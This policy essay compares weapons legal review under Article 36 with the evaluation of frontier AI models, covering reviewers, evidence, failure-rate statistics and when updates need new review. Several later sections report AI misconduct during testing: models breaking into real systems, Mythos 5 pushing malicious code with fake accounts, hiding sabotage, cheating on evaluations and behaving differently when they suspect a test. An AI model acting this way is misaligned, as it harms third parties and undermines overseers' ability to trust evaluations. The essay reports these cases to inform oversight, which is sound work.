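Lawand and colleagues, relying on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, insist that a state buying a weapon cannot simply adopt the manufacturer's or another government's conclusion about whether the weapon is legal.

Another government's finding may be of limited use, even if it is honest, because states have joined different treaties and sometimes interpret the same treaty differently. For example, a state that has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions cannot adopt the conclusion of a state that has not. The UK Ministry of Defence gives these differences as its reason for reviewing equipment that foreign forces already use.

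Manufacturers have a motive to present their own weapons favorably. McClelland (2003), a military lawyer, warned that they inevitably concentrate on a weapon's good points in their documents and may make impressive claims about its accuracy or even its legality. He wanted the buyer to check any claim of legality separately, since the duty to review belongs to the state, not the company.

The Dutch commission may give weight to a foreign government's assessment if that government is willing to substantiate it, or if past experience gives reason to trust it. It never accepts a private manufacturer's assurance as sufficient. Under American rules, if the Navy wants a weapon that the Army has already reviewed, the Navy still needs its own review. However, Daoust and colleagues suggested that some countries that import their weapons see no need for a review procedure because they rely on the exporter's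 review.

An AI developer that declares its own model safe to release is in the same position as a weapons manufacturer, and no weapons buyer could lawfully rely only on the manufacturer's opinion. This is probably the clearest warning in weapons law about developer-run review.

That rule applies only to weapons that a state buys. When a state designs a weapon itself, it is both builder and reviewer. Article 36 allows this because the state must answer for the weapon's use. California's law, which binds large developers to their own frameworks, makes them a little more like such a state. But when a company sells a weapon to an army, the buyer also reviews it, and has lawyers, test ranges and a legal duty to do so. When a company releases a model to the public, most of its customers have none of these. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot can check whether it summarises patients' notes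 correctly, but is not equipped to find out whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Who reviews frontier models

The company's own staff carry out most of an AI review. Its safety researchers run or commission the tests and advise on release, and senior managers decide. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The Dutch minister of defence similarly decides on the advice of a commission, but is accountable to parliament, not to a board and investors as a chief executive is.

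Several outside bodies also examine models:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that companies choose to submit. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many of the other leading developers joined in May 2026, according to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. Sexton considers its budget of $15 million too small for systematic testing.
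- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models by agreement with their developers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Unlike the other bodies here, it can draw on the Commission's legal powers.
- METR, the independent evaluator, works with whatever access companies grant it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that they use internally.

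A company can release a model without approval from any of these bodies. They are fully external evaluators, since they didn't build the models and don't profit from selling them. Most weapons reviewers are not external in this sense, but they have an official role in the process, whereas the bodies that rely on agreement can take part only if the company lets them.

### An outside check on Anthropic's August report

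In one case, a company's assessment of itself can be compared with an outsider's. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered, among other things, the danger that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. The company wrote that its Claude models produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

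METR then examined that part of the report with unusually good access. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw a private version of the risk report. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

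In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

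These figures don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is still less than double. METR also had data up to October, while the report was about models from July.

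The disagreement over the threshold matters more, because the company had to judge whether its own threshold had been crossed. If Anthropic got that wrong, the error suited its interests. A single case can't establish a bias, and an honest reviewer could have read such uncertain evidence the same way. But the case does show why a second opinion is useful even when both sides agree that the immediate danger is low.

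Anthropic also deserves some credit for making the comparison possible. It gave METR access and let it publish its criticism, although it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its estimate of the speed-up. METR's earlier review, from May 2026, covered the same part of Anthropic's February report, and METR updated it to reflect changes that it expected the company to make. No defence ministry in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey reported opening an individual weapons review to an outside body that could publish its disagreement.

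### The case for developer-run review

The people who trained a model know how they did it, where earlier versions failed and which test results look odd. An outside reviewer has to learn all this before assessing the model. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic judging one kind of risk, and still found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Speed is a related problem. Sexton supports compulsory vetting of models before release, but he concedes that companies release new ones every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. An understaffed agency with the power to hold back releases could delay useful models without examining them any better than their developers did.

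The third argument concerns access, and it has a precedent in weapons law. During the negotiations on the Additional Protocols, delegates discussed a central agency that would conduct the reviews for all states. McClelland thought the idea flawed. He argued that reviews work best when each state fits them into its own process for buying weapons, and that no government would give an international body the secrets a proper review needs. AI companies can make a similar argument about trade secrets and model weights.

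However, McClelland was arguing for review by each state rather than by an international agency. He was not defending review by the manufacturer, whose claims he wanted the state to check. His argument about secrecy is also weaker when the evaluator is a national agency. CAISI already tests unreleased models, and Sexton points out that a government agency can consult classified information about threats more easily than a private auditor. A developer's own reviewers may know the model best but still know less than the government about who might misuse it.

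### Objections to government vetting

Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, opposes compulsory vetting because a government that can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, and he expects those demands to grow. An administration might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, which began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel would keep the voluntary tests at CAISI, and cites a proposal that companies share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release.

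China's regulators worked in a political system that already censored speech, so their example shows only that a power of approval can widen. An American case is more relevant. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, was treated very differently, and asks whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon played a part.

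He reaches the opposite conclusion from Loesel. He thinks the government already has a veto and uses it unpredictably, so a statutory process with published criteria would restrain the government. The episode partly supports both views, since it shows that officials can misuse control over releases and that they can have this control without a vetting law.

Weapons reviews offer little guidance on who should review frontier AI. A state that rejects one of its own weapons deprives only itself, so the review gives it no leverage over anyone else. But a government that rejects a chatbot takes it away from a private company and its users, who may include the government's critics.

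### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

Recent American plans would keep the review inside the company but involve outsiders. At a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted the 31 December deadline for internal safety teams and outside auditors, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance with the White House accord. Because the accord is voluntary, meeting these dates depends on the companies' goodwill.

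An auditor hired by the company it checks has a conflict of interest. Sexton warns that the licensed private auditors in two congressional proposals could become rubber stamps because the developers they check would pay them. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment, but it still needs the company's permission to come back. A ministry also pays its weapons lawyers, but it can't switch to a more accommodating lawyer as easily as a company can switch auditors. The dismissals at the Pentagon suggest, however, that a ministry can put pressure on its lawyers in other ways.

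Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the laboratories. An evaluator present during training could notice problems that one who visited shortly before release would miss. The British system already works somewhat like this, since the reviewing lawyer follows a weapon from an early stage and stays in constant contact with the procurement team. The lawyer depends on the team for information but answers to a different chain of command. An evaluator inside an AI company would similarly need to be employed by someone else and have the right to report problems outside the company.

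## The evidence a reviewer works from

A reviewer depends on other people for most of the facts. Buchan does not expect weapons reviewers to be doctors or engineers, but they have to make sense of ballistics data, computer models, laboratory studies and medical assessments. Even a careful reviewer will make mistakes if those documents are incomplete or describe tests that have little to do with battlefield conditions.

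### The weapons reviewer's file

Germany has the most detailed list of required documents among the nine countries that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed in 2017. Together with the other countries' answers, it gives a fair idea of what a reviewer receives and from whom:

- The manufacturer supplies a technical description, which the Belgian commission always requests.
- The armed forces state the intended use. The German file must also describe any risks that remain when soldiers use the weapon as intended.
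- Data on accuracy and reliability come from the manufacturer and from tests during procurement.
- Medical experts assess what the weapon does to the human body. For non-lethal weapons, the Pentagon requires a study of how likely the weapon is to have the desired effect and how likely it is to injure someone seriously.
- A further document covers the natural environment. Belgian reviewers look for toxic waste, scattered ammunition and unexploded devices, and British reviewers consult environmental specialists.

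Dutch reviewers don't usually consider reliability, though they can if they have the data. Procurement staff already test for it, because an unreliable weapon endangers the soldiers who use it. This division of labour makes more sense for a rifle that might jam than for an autonomous weapon, whose reliability becomes a legal matter because a fault in how it recognises targets can kill civilians.

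Reviewers can go beyond the documents they receive. The Belgian commission may run its own tests if it thinks them necessary and possible, or use results from other states. For non-lethal projectiles, it has drawn on work by Belgium's Royal Military Academy, whose staff fired at dummies and modelled the impact numerically. With those results, the commission could suggest lawful ways to use the weapons and recommend guidelines on safe distances. This is probably the survey's clearest example of a measurement leading directly to a condition on use.

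The German steering group can at any time ask for more information or a new assessment from inside or outside the armed forces. If the Dutch commission decides it lacks the capacity for specialist tests, it can ask a scientific institute or the service that wants the weapon to run them, or have the manufacturer run tests to the commission's requirements. At the least, it checks the manufacturer's data against public sources. Sweden's delegation leaves testing to the authority that requested the review, but can demand more if the results are unscientific or hard to interpret.

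Nearly all these powers are optional, and the survey has no figures on how often reviewers use them. New Zealand leaves most testing to the team acquiring the weapon and appears to have no national standards for it. A reviewer there may therefore be relying on tests designed by people who want to buy the weapon.

### Why AI weakens the file

A test is useful to a reviewer only if the weapon will later behave as it did in the test. Someone who has measured how far a rifle bullet drops at 200 and 400 metres can use physics to calculate the drop at 300. There is no similar formula for predicting what a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, will do, and its developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular result.

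Buchan points out that a system could have an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians by luck. If every combatant in the trials wore a helmet and no civilian did, the system might have learned to recognise helmets. The trials would not reveal the mistake, and in use the system might take construction workers in helmets for combatants.

A system trained on incomplete, biased or artificially generated data can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Goussac and Liivoja call such systems brittle, meaning that their performance can fall when conditions differ from those in the training data. Some systems also keep learning after testing, so they can acquire behaviour that no tester has seen.

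Enemies can exploit these weaknesses. Someone who tampers with the training data can make a model misclassify certain targets, and tests under normal conditions would not reveal the problem. An enemy can also cause errors without touching the software, for example by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported, after joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that tampering with training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

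Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. Some lawyers would add a "functional review" for autonomous weapons, but this review would also depend on good test data.

The people best able to explain an AI system usually work for the company that built it. According to Goussac and Liivoja, industry holds much of the information and expertise that a meaningful review requires, including knowledge of how to test the system. Companies may withhold this information to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. Classification rules can also block access, and a ministry may have no one who can interpret the material even if it receives it. The state may therefore be unable to carry out a weapon review that the law still requires.

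The Dutch arrangement for manufacturers' tests offers a partial remedy. If the reviewer writes the requirements and the company runs the tests, the ministry gets relevant results without needing the company's source code. The ministry would still have to trust the company to run the tests honestly, and it would need enough expertise to choose the tests.

### What a clean record can prove

The following calculation illustrates how low a failure rate a reviewer can assume for a system that passes every test. No ministry is known to use this method.

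Let *p* be the chance that the system fails in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is poor when *n* is very small, so the table gives exact values.

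| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time. To support a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the number required.

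Even these modest claims depend on strong assumptions. The trials must be independent, testers must notice every failure, and the test conditions must match those in which forces will use the weapon. If testers show a system 1,000 photographs of the same 20 people, for example, the effective number of independent trials may be closer to 20, which gives a bound of 14 per cent.

The last assumption matters in cases like Buchan's armed vehicle, which recognises civilians well in good weather but badly in poor conditions. If the vehicle completed 1,000 trials without a failure, 990 in sunshine and 10 in rain, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3 per cent overall but 26 per cent in rain. A commander who sends it out in a wet month cannot rely on the lower figure.

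The calculation treats failures as chance events, so it doesn't hold when an adversary can cause them deliberately. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the vehicle mistake a school bus for an army truck. A thousand random tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing that pattern, but an enemy who finds it can use it every time.

### What evaluators of frontier models measure

A developer's file on a new model partly resembles a ministry's file on a weapon, but it contains tests of the model instead of ballistics and medical reports. The tests cover what the model can do in areas such as biology, chemistry and computer attacks, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it acts against its instructions. Some consist of hundreds of automatically scored questions. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a long task.

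One of AISI's agent tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI counts how many steps a model completes as it uses more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and two other recent models are averages over 10 runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Models kept making progress as they were given more tokens, so an evaluator who stops early will underestimate what they can do.

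The calculation above also applies to dangerous abilities. If a model never completes an attack in 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, and a larger budget could raise it further. AISI's score is more informative than a pass or fail because it shows how close each model came, but it does not remove this uncertainty.

High scores can mislead too. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it lacks, although the ability to find shortcuts may itself be worrying.

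In safeguard tests, a model might refuse thousands of ordinary requests for help with a weapon and still comply with one carefully built prompt, known as a jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a prompt circulates, the refusal rate the developer measured no longer shows how often the model will refuse attackers.

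Most published benchmarks also provide little information about consistency, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated in November. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

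Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a wrong answer would be surprising, so the scores don't measure how often models err in everyday work. But the consistent score is often the relevant one for a reviewer, because a safeguard that works on 97 per cent of attempts gives little protection against someone who can try again.

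### How much time and access evaluators get

Outside evaluators in Britain and the United States have no fixed period to test a model before release, because the developer decides when to hand it over. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic was not delaying a release, and the proposal Loesel cites would give government testers only a few weeks.

A developer can also decide not to submit a model at all. Jones (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI included the model in published experiments only after customers had it.

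When companies do cooperate, reviewers can get very good access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tests models with some safety filters switched off to find out what the models can do without them. For its autumn investigation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, it could also read the full reasoning that each model wrote out before acting. Few weapons reviewers are likely to have had anything comparable, because a missile produces no written account of why it changed course.

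Access to a model's reasoning matters because an evaluator who sees only the finished work could miss what the model is doing. In one test, AISI gave models a work history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. It then checked whether the models that continued the sabotage presented their work as harmless. Mythos Preview's reasoning and actions differed in this way in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier Anthropic models.

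The developer still holds far more evidence than any outside reviewer sees. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed.

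Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case of similar severity. No outside body could have conducted that search without the company. But Anthropic's first search was incomplete, and the company discovered the gap only because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. This matters for deciding who should hold the file, because only the developer can assemble it, and the developer tends to do so better when somebody else will read it.

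### Models that recognise a test

AISI's own testing went wrong in July 2026. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

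At that rate, an evaluator with only ten runs would have had about one chance in ten of seeing nothing wrong.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers replayed the worst run inside a simulation. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code, then edited the summary the model was using to keep track of its work. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

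After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between what they said and did depended on how the researchers phrased the question. A developer that relied on asking its model what it would do could therefore have collected reassuring evidence about a model that behaved quite differently.

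The seventh model in the comparison, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these runs. This may be progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model's awareness that it might be in a test. It mentioned this possibility in its reasoning more often than earlier Anthropic models did, and models that suspect their conduct is being tested generally do not attack. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the findings.

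AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until someone settles that, Opus 5.5's clean runs cannot support a bound of the kind in the table. The bound assumes the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and a model that can tell testing from use may behave differently.

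Other good results are open to the same doubt. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four frontier models. AISI's account of its sabotage tests lists models' recognition of tests as an important limitation. Disguising the tests better would help, but it is hard to do. Also that month, AISI described placing an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

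A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described the real people it was attacking as simulated, and often gave poor reasons. In later experiments it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model believes that nothing is real. So bad behaviour in a test is much stronger evidence of a problem than good behaviour is of safety.

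### Which side has the better evidence

AI developers can run far more tests than defence ministries can. No ministry would fire 30,000 missiles to establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but a developer can put 30,000 short questions to a model fairly cheaply. Long agent tasks are much harder to repeat that often. At 100 million tokens each, 30,000 runs would use 3 trillion tokens, which probably helps explain why evaluators settle for ten runs.

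A given number of test runs is weaker evidence when there are more conditions to cover. Three conditions matter for Buchan's vehicle: speed, ground and weather. With two settings for each, testers have eight combinations to examine, and 1,000 trials of each would take 8,000 runs. A general-purpose model that handles 50 languages and 1,000 subjects has 50,000 combinations, before counting the ways users might phrase a request. Running 1,000 trials of each would take 50 million runs and still would not cover deliberate attacks.

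A ministry reviewing a conventional weapon has better evidence than a reviewer of frontier AI. The ministry's file may be thin, and the manufacturer may have written much of it, but the weapon has a limited set of uses, obeys known physics and cannot change its behavior because it is being tested. An artillery shell that passes its trials therefore warrants more confidence than a chatbot that passes a hundred times as many.

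The ministry loses most of that advantage when it buys an AI weapon. Like an AI developer, it must review a system with opaque reasoning and brittle performance, but it often lacks the developer's training data, engineers or records. A government reviewing a commercial model for military use may be in the weakest position, because the model's uses are also hard to define.

A developer's evidence is more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If tests show that a model can plan a network attack or will deceive a stranger to finish a task, the developer has good grounds to hold it back or strengthen its safeguards. Most release decisions, however, rest on tests that found no such danger, and those results justify much less, perhaps a release to a limited group of users whose activity the company can watch.

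## When a review is held and when an update requires a new one

Engineers can redraw a missile if a lawyer finds a legal fault while the design is still on paper. If she finds it after the factory has delivered 500 missiles, the ministry has to refit or scrap them, and the officials who signed the contract will hope she is wrong. Lawand and colleagues give the same reason for reviewing early, noting that procurement can take several years and that a state that checks the law only at the end may have paid for a weapon it can't use.

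Their guide therefore calls for several reviews. A state that builds its own weapon should review the design, then the prototypes during development and testing. It should finish these reviews before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon should review it while still considering the purchase. One early review is not enough because a weapon's technical features and expected uses can change during development.

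### Why reviews come late

There is not much to review at the design stage. Germany therefore splits the review of a complex weapon into phases that follow the steps of its development, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. For a guided missile, an early phase could settle whether the planned warhead falls under a specific ban, since that depends on what the warhead contains. Reviewers would have to wait for trials to judge whether the missile can hit a barracks without hitting the houses next to it. The German steering group can also raise further legal points later in the procurement process. Most German reviews end in criteria for the decision to buy, so they are most useful before that decision.

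Switzerland starts its review when officials draft a weapon's specifications. It can review the weapon again after choosing a model or manufacturer, and it does not buy the weapon without confirmation that it complies with international law. The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point in a weapons project.

The Dutch commission waits for a request from one of the armed services before reviewing a weapon. Sweden's delegation also waits for a request, though it encourages early reviews. In the United States, a 1974 Pentagon instruction required a review before the first production contract. The Pentagon cancelled that instruction in 1991, and by 2017 its general policy did not specify at what stage a review should take place.

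The Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain all have a faster review process for urgent operational needs, and Britain gives the modification of weapons already in service as an example of its use. In Belgium, legal advisers can assess a weapon on their own if the commission cannot meet in time, for instance when troops abroad need to use another country's ammunition. Changes made during a war are therefore likely to get the quickest review.

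Damian Copeland, an Australian lawyer who has reviewed weapons for more than 15 years, told Australian Defence Magazine in 2025 that legal requirements should enter a project before "critical design decisions are locked in". He argued that the legal risk of a weapon operated by a person usually lies in how that person uses it, whereas much of the risk of AI is in the system itself, where it is harder to correct later. He was promoting Lawful by Design, a legal advisory firm's initiative to get manufacturers to treat the law of war as a design requirement and governments to ask bidders for evidence of compliance. The firm would benefit if more manufacturers sought advice early, but his argument that late corrections are harder holds regardless.

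Early involvement can weaken a lawyer's independence. A lawyer who has spent two years helping engineers with a design may find it hard to reject the result. Britain reduces this risk by requiring a second lawyer to go over the draft.

### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, and armed forces modify their weapons constantly. Governments and lawyers use several tests to decide which modifications need another review:

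- The ICRC counts as new a weapon "modified in a way that alters its function". It also lists any weapon that has passed a review "but that is subsequently modified", without saying how large the modification must be.
- The UK Ministry of Defence promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.
- Switzerland requires one if a modification alters the weapon's performance or its intended use.
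- The Tallinn Manual refers to "significant changes", and Australia to weapons that are "materially modified".

Buchan adopts the test of material change and illustrates it with two cases. In one, a state uses AI software for passive defence inside its own networks, then modifies it to pursue attackers and engage them on their own networks. In the other, engineers reduce the size and weight of an AI-enabled drone so that it uses less fuel. He thinks only the software change requires a new review.

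The software is the easy case because every test gives the same answer. Its function has changed from defense to attack, which raises new legal questions. A program that stays inside its owner's network may not be a weapon. Once it enters other people's computers, a reviewer has to ask whether it can distinguish a military server from a hospital's, and what happens if the enemy has routed an attack through civilian machines.

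The drone is a harder case than Buchan suggests. Fuel consumption is part of performance, so the Swiss test seems to require a new review, and the British test probably does too if the lighter drone can fly farther. Longer range can matter legally. If the original review assumed that the drone would operate over open country near the front, and it can now reach a city 80 kilometres behind the front, it will encounter far more civilians than the reviewers considered. Buchan's answer is right only if the armed forces keep using the drone as before.

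A review can also become outdated when the weapon itself hasn't changed, for example if an army uses it in a different environment or against a different kind of target. Lawand and colleagues call for a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it, and the Belgian commission must reconsider its advice when it receives new information. Norway reviews existing weapons again when it takes on new legal obligations. The Dutch commission can approve a weapon on condition of another review after a set time, and in 2015 it extensively modified one of its earlier opinions.

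There is no settled threshold for how much a weapon can be modified before it needs a new review. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists this threshold among six themes in governments' submissions to the United Nations on reviewing autonomous weapons.

### Review across the life of a system

The question of whether a change requires a new review comes up far more often with software. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a barristers' article from Pump Court Chambers for arms manufacturers, describes how a single review at adoption becomes a series of reviews that follows the developer's releases. Any update that changes how a system selects or engages targets could reopen the legal assessment and delay delivery. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja argue that acquiring AI is more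 like paying for a service than buying a piece of equipment, because AI systems need repeated changes to stay safe and effective. A review designed for a one-off purchase therefore suits AI poorly.

In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) asked whether the traditional method of legal review was enough for autonomous weapons. In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland concludes that it is not. A traditional review assesses whether a weapon is lawful in its normal use and leaves the commander to apply targeting rules such as distinction and proportionality. An autonomous weapon does part of the commander's job, so somebody has to check beforehand whether it can do that part lawfully.

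Copeland proposes two additions, which he summarises in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). One is a "functional review", which examines whether the software can perform each targeting task lawfully. For Buchan's armed vehicle, one such task is telling combatants from civilians. The reviewer would identify the rules that govern this task, decide how accurate the vehicle must be to satisfy them, and then obtain test data from realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. From the results she would work out how much human control the vehicle needs in each setting and confirm who is responsible for its actions. If engineers add AI to an existing weapon, the functional review can follow the traditional steps.

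The other addition extends the review over the system's whole life, in three stages. First, in the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, which includes the traditional review, the state decides before anyone uses the weapon in war whether it is lawful. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in service.

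Australia adopted much of this in its revised guide of April 2024, which extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception to use in service and contains a part based on the functional review. The Australian Defence Force planned to test the functional step for 12 to 24 months, a period that ended by about April 2026. No results appear to be public, so people outside the Australian government can't tell whether the step caught faults that a traditional review would have missed, or how much work it added.

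Buchan argues that states do not have to review AI weapons continuously. Article 36 refers to new weapons, so in his view a weapon that has been reviewed needs another review only if it changes materially. The wording supports him, since the article lists study, development, acquisition and adoption but not use. A state that wants a legal basis for monitoring weapons in service can instead rely on the general duty to ensure respect for the law of war.

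A practical consideration also supports his view. Sweden's delegation conducts two or three reviews a year, and a single AI system with monthly updates would add twelve more if each update needed a full review.

### Small updates that add up

The test of material change can fail when many small updates add up to a large change. Suppose the version that passed review mistakes a civilian for a combatant in 1 per cent of encounters, and each monthly update raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. Few people would call a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent material, but after twelve updates the rate is 2.2 per cent, more than twice what it was at review.

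Testers who compared each update with the one before it would probably miss the drift. They would need about 163,000 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, but only about 1,700 to detect the whole rise from 1.0 to 2.2 per cent. A reviewer should therefore compare every update with the last version that passed a review. Buchan's test allows this because he does not say which earlier version is the baseline. The twelve small changes would then be assessed together as one large change.

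Averages can also hide a change. Retraining a neural network to recognise trucks better may unintentionally alter how it classifies people in the rain. The Pump Court article advises manufacturers to keep logs that show a government what changed between releases and what the change does not affect. This is good advice for ordinary software, but a log of a neural network's new training data cannot show which behaviour changed. Only tests can show that. When a series of trials without a failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate, that limit applies only to the version tested.

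Copeland and Buchan are closer on this than they appear. Somebody has to keep measuring a system to notice a material change, and Copeland's governance stage consists mostly of such measurement. A sensible division of labour would have engineers run the same tests on every update and compare the results with limits the lawyers set at the last review. The lawyers would review the system again only when a result crossed a limit or the armed forces wanted to use the system differently.

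### Weapons that learn in the field

Engineers can stop a system from learning before they deliver it, so that it changes only when they update it. If they let it keep learning in use, it can change between missions without an update to trigger a review.

Some of that learning is harmless. A gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle is still doing what its reviewers approved, only better. If it learns to fire when targets pass close to a crowd because it hits more of them that way, it has increased the danger to civilians, and the approval no longer covers what it does. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum distance from civilians that learning cannot change.

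Many lawyers who write about weapons that keep learning favour periodic reviews after deployment. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and a review of the past three months may find that the weapon has already been used unlawfully. To keep the review preventive, the reviewer has to approve both the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review. If the reviewer can't predict that range with confidence, the state has to limit what the weapon can learn or review it more often.

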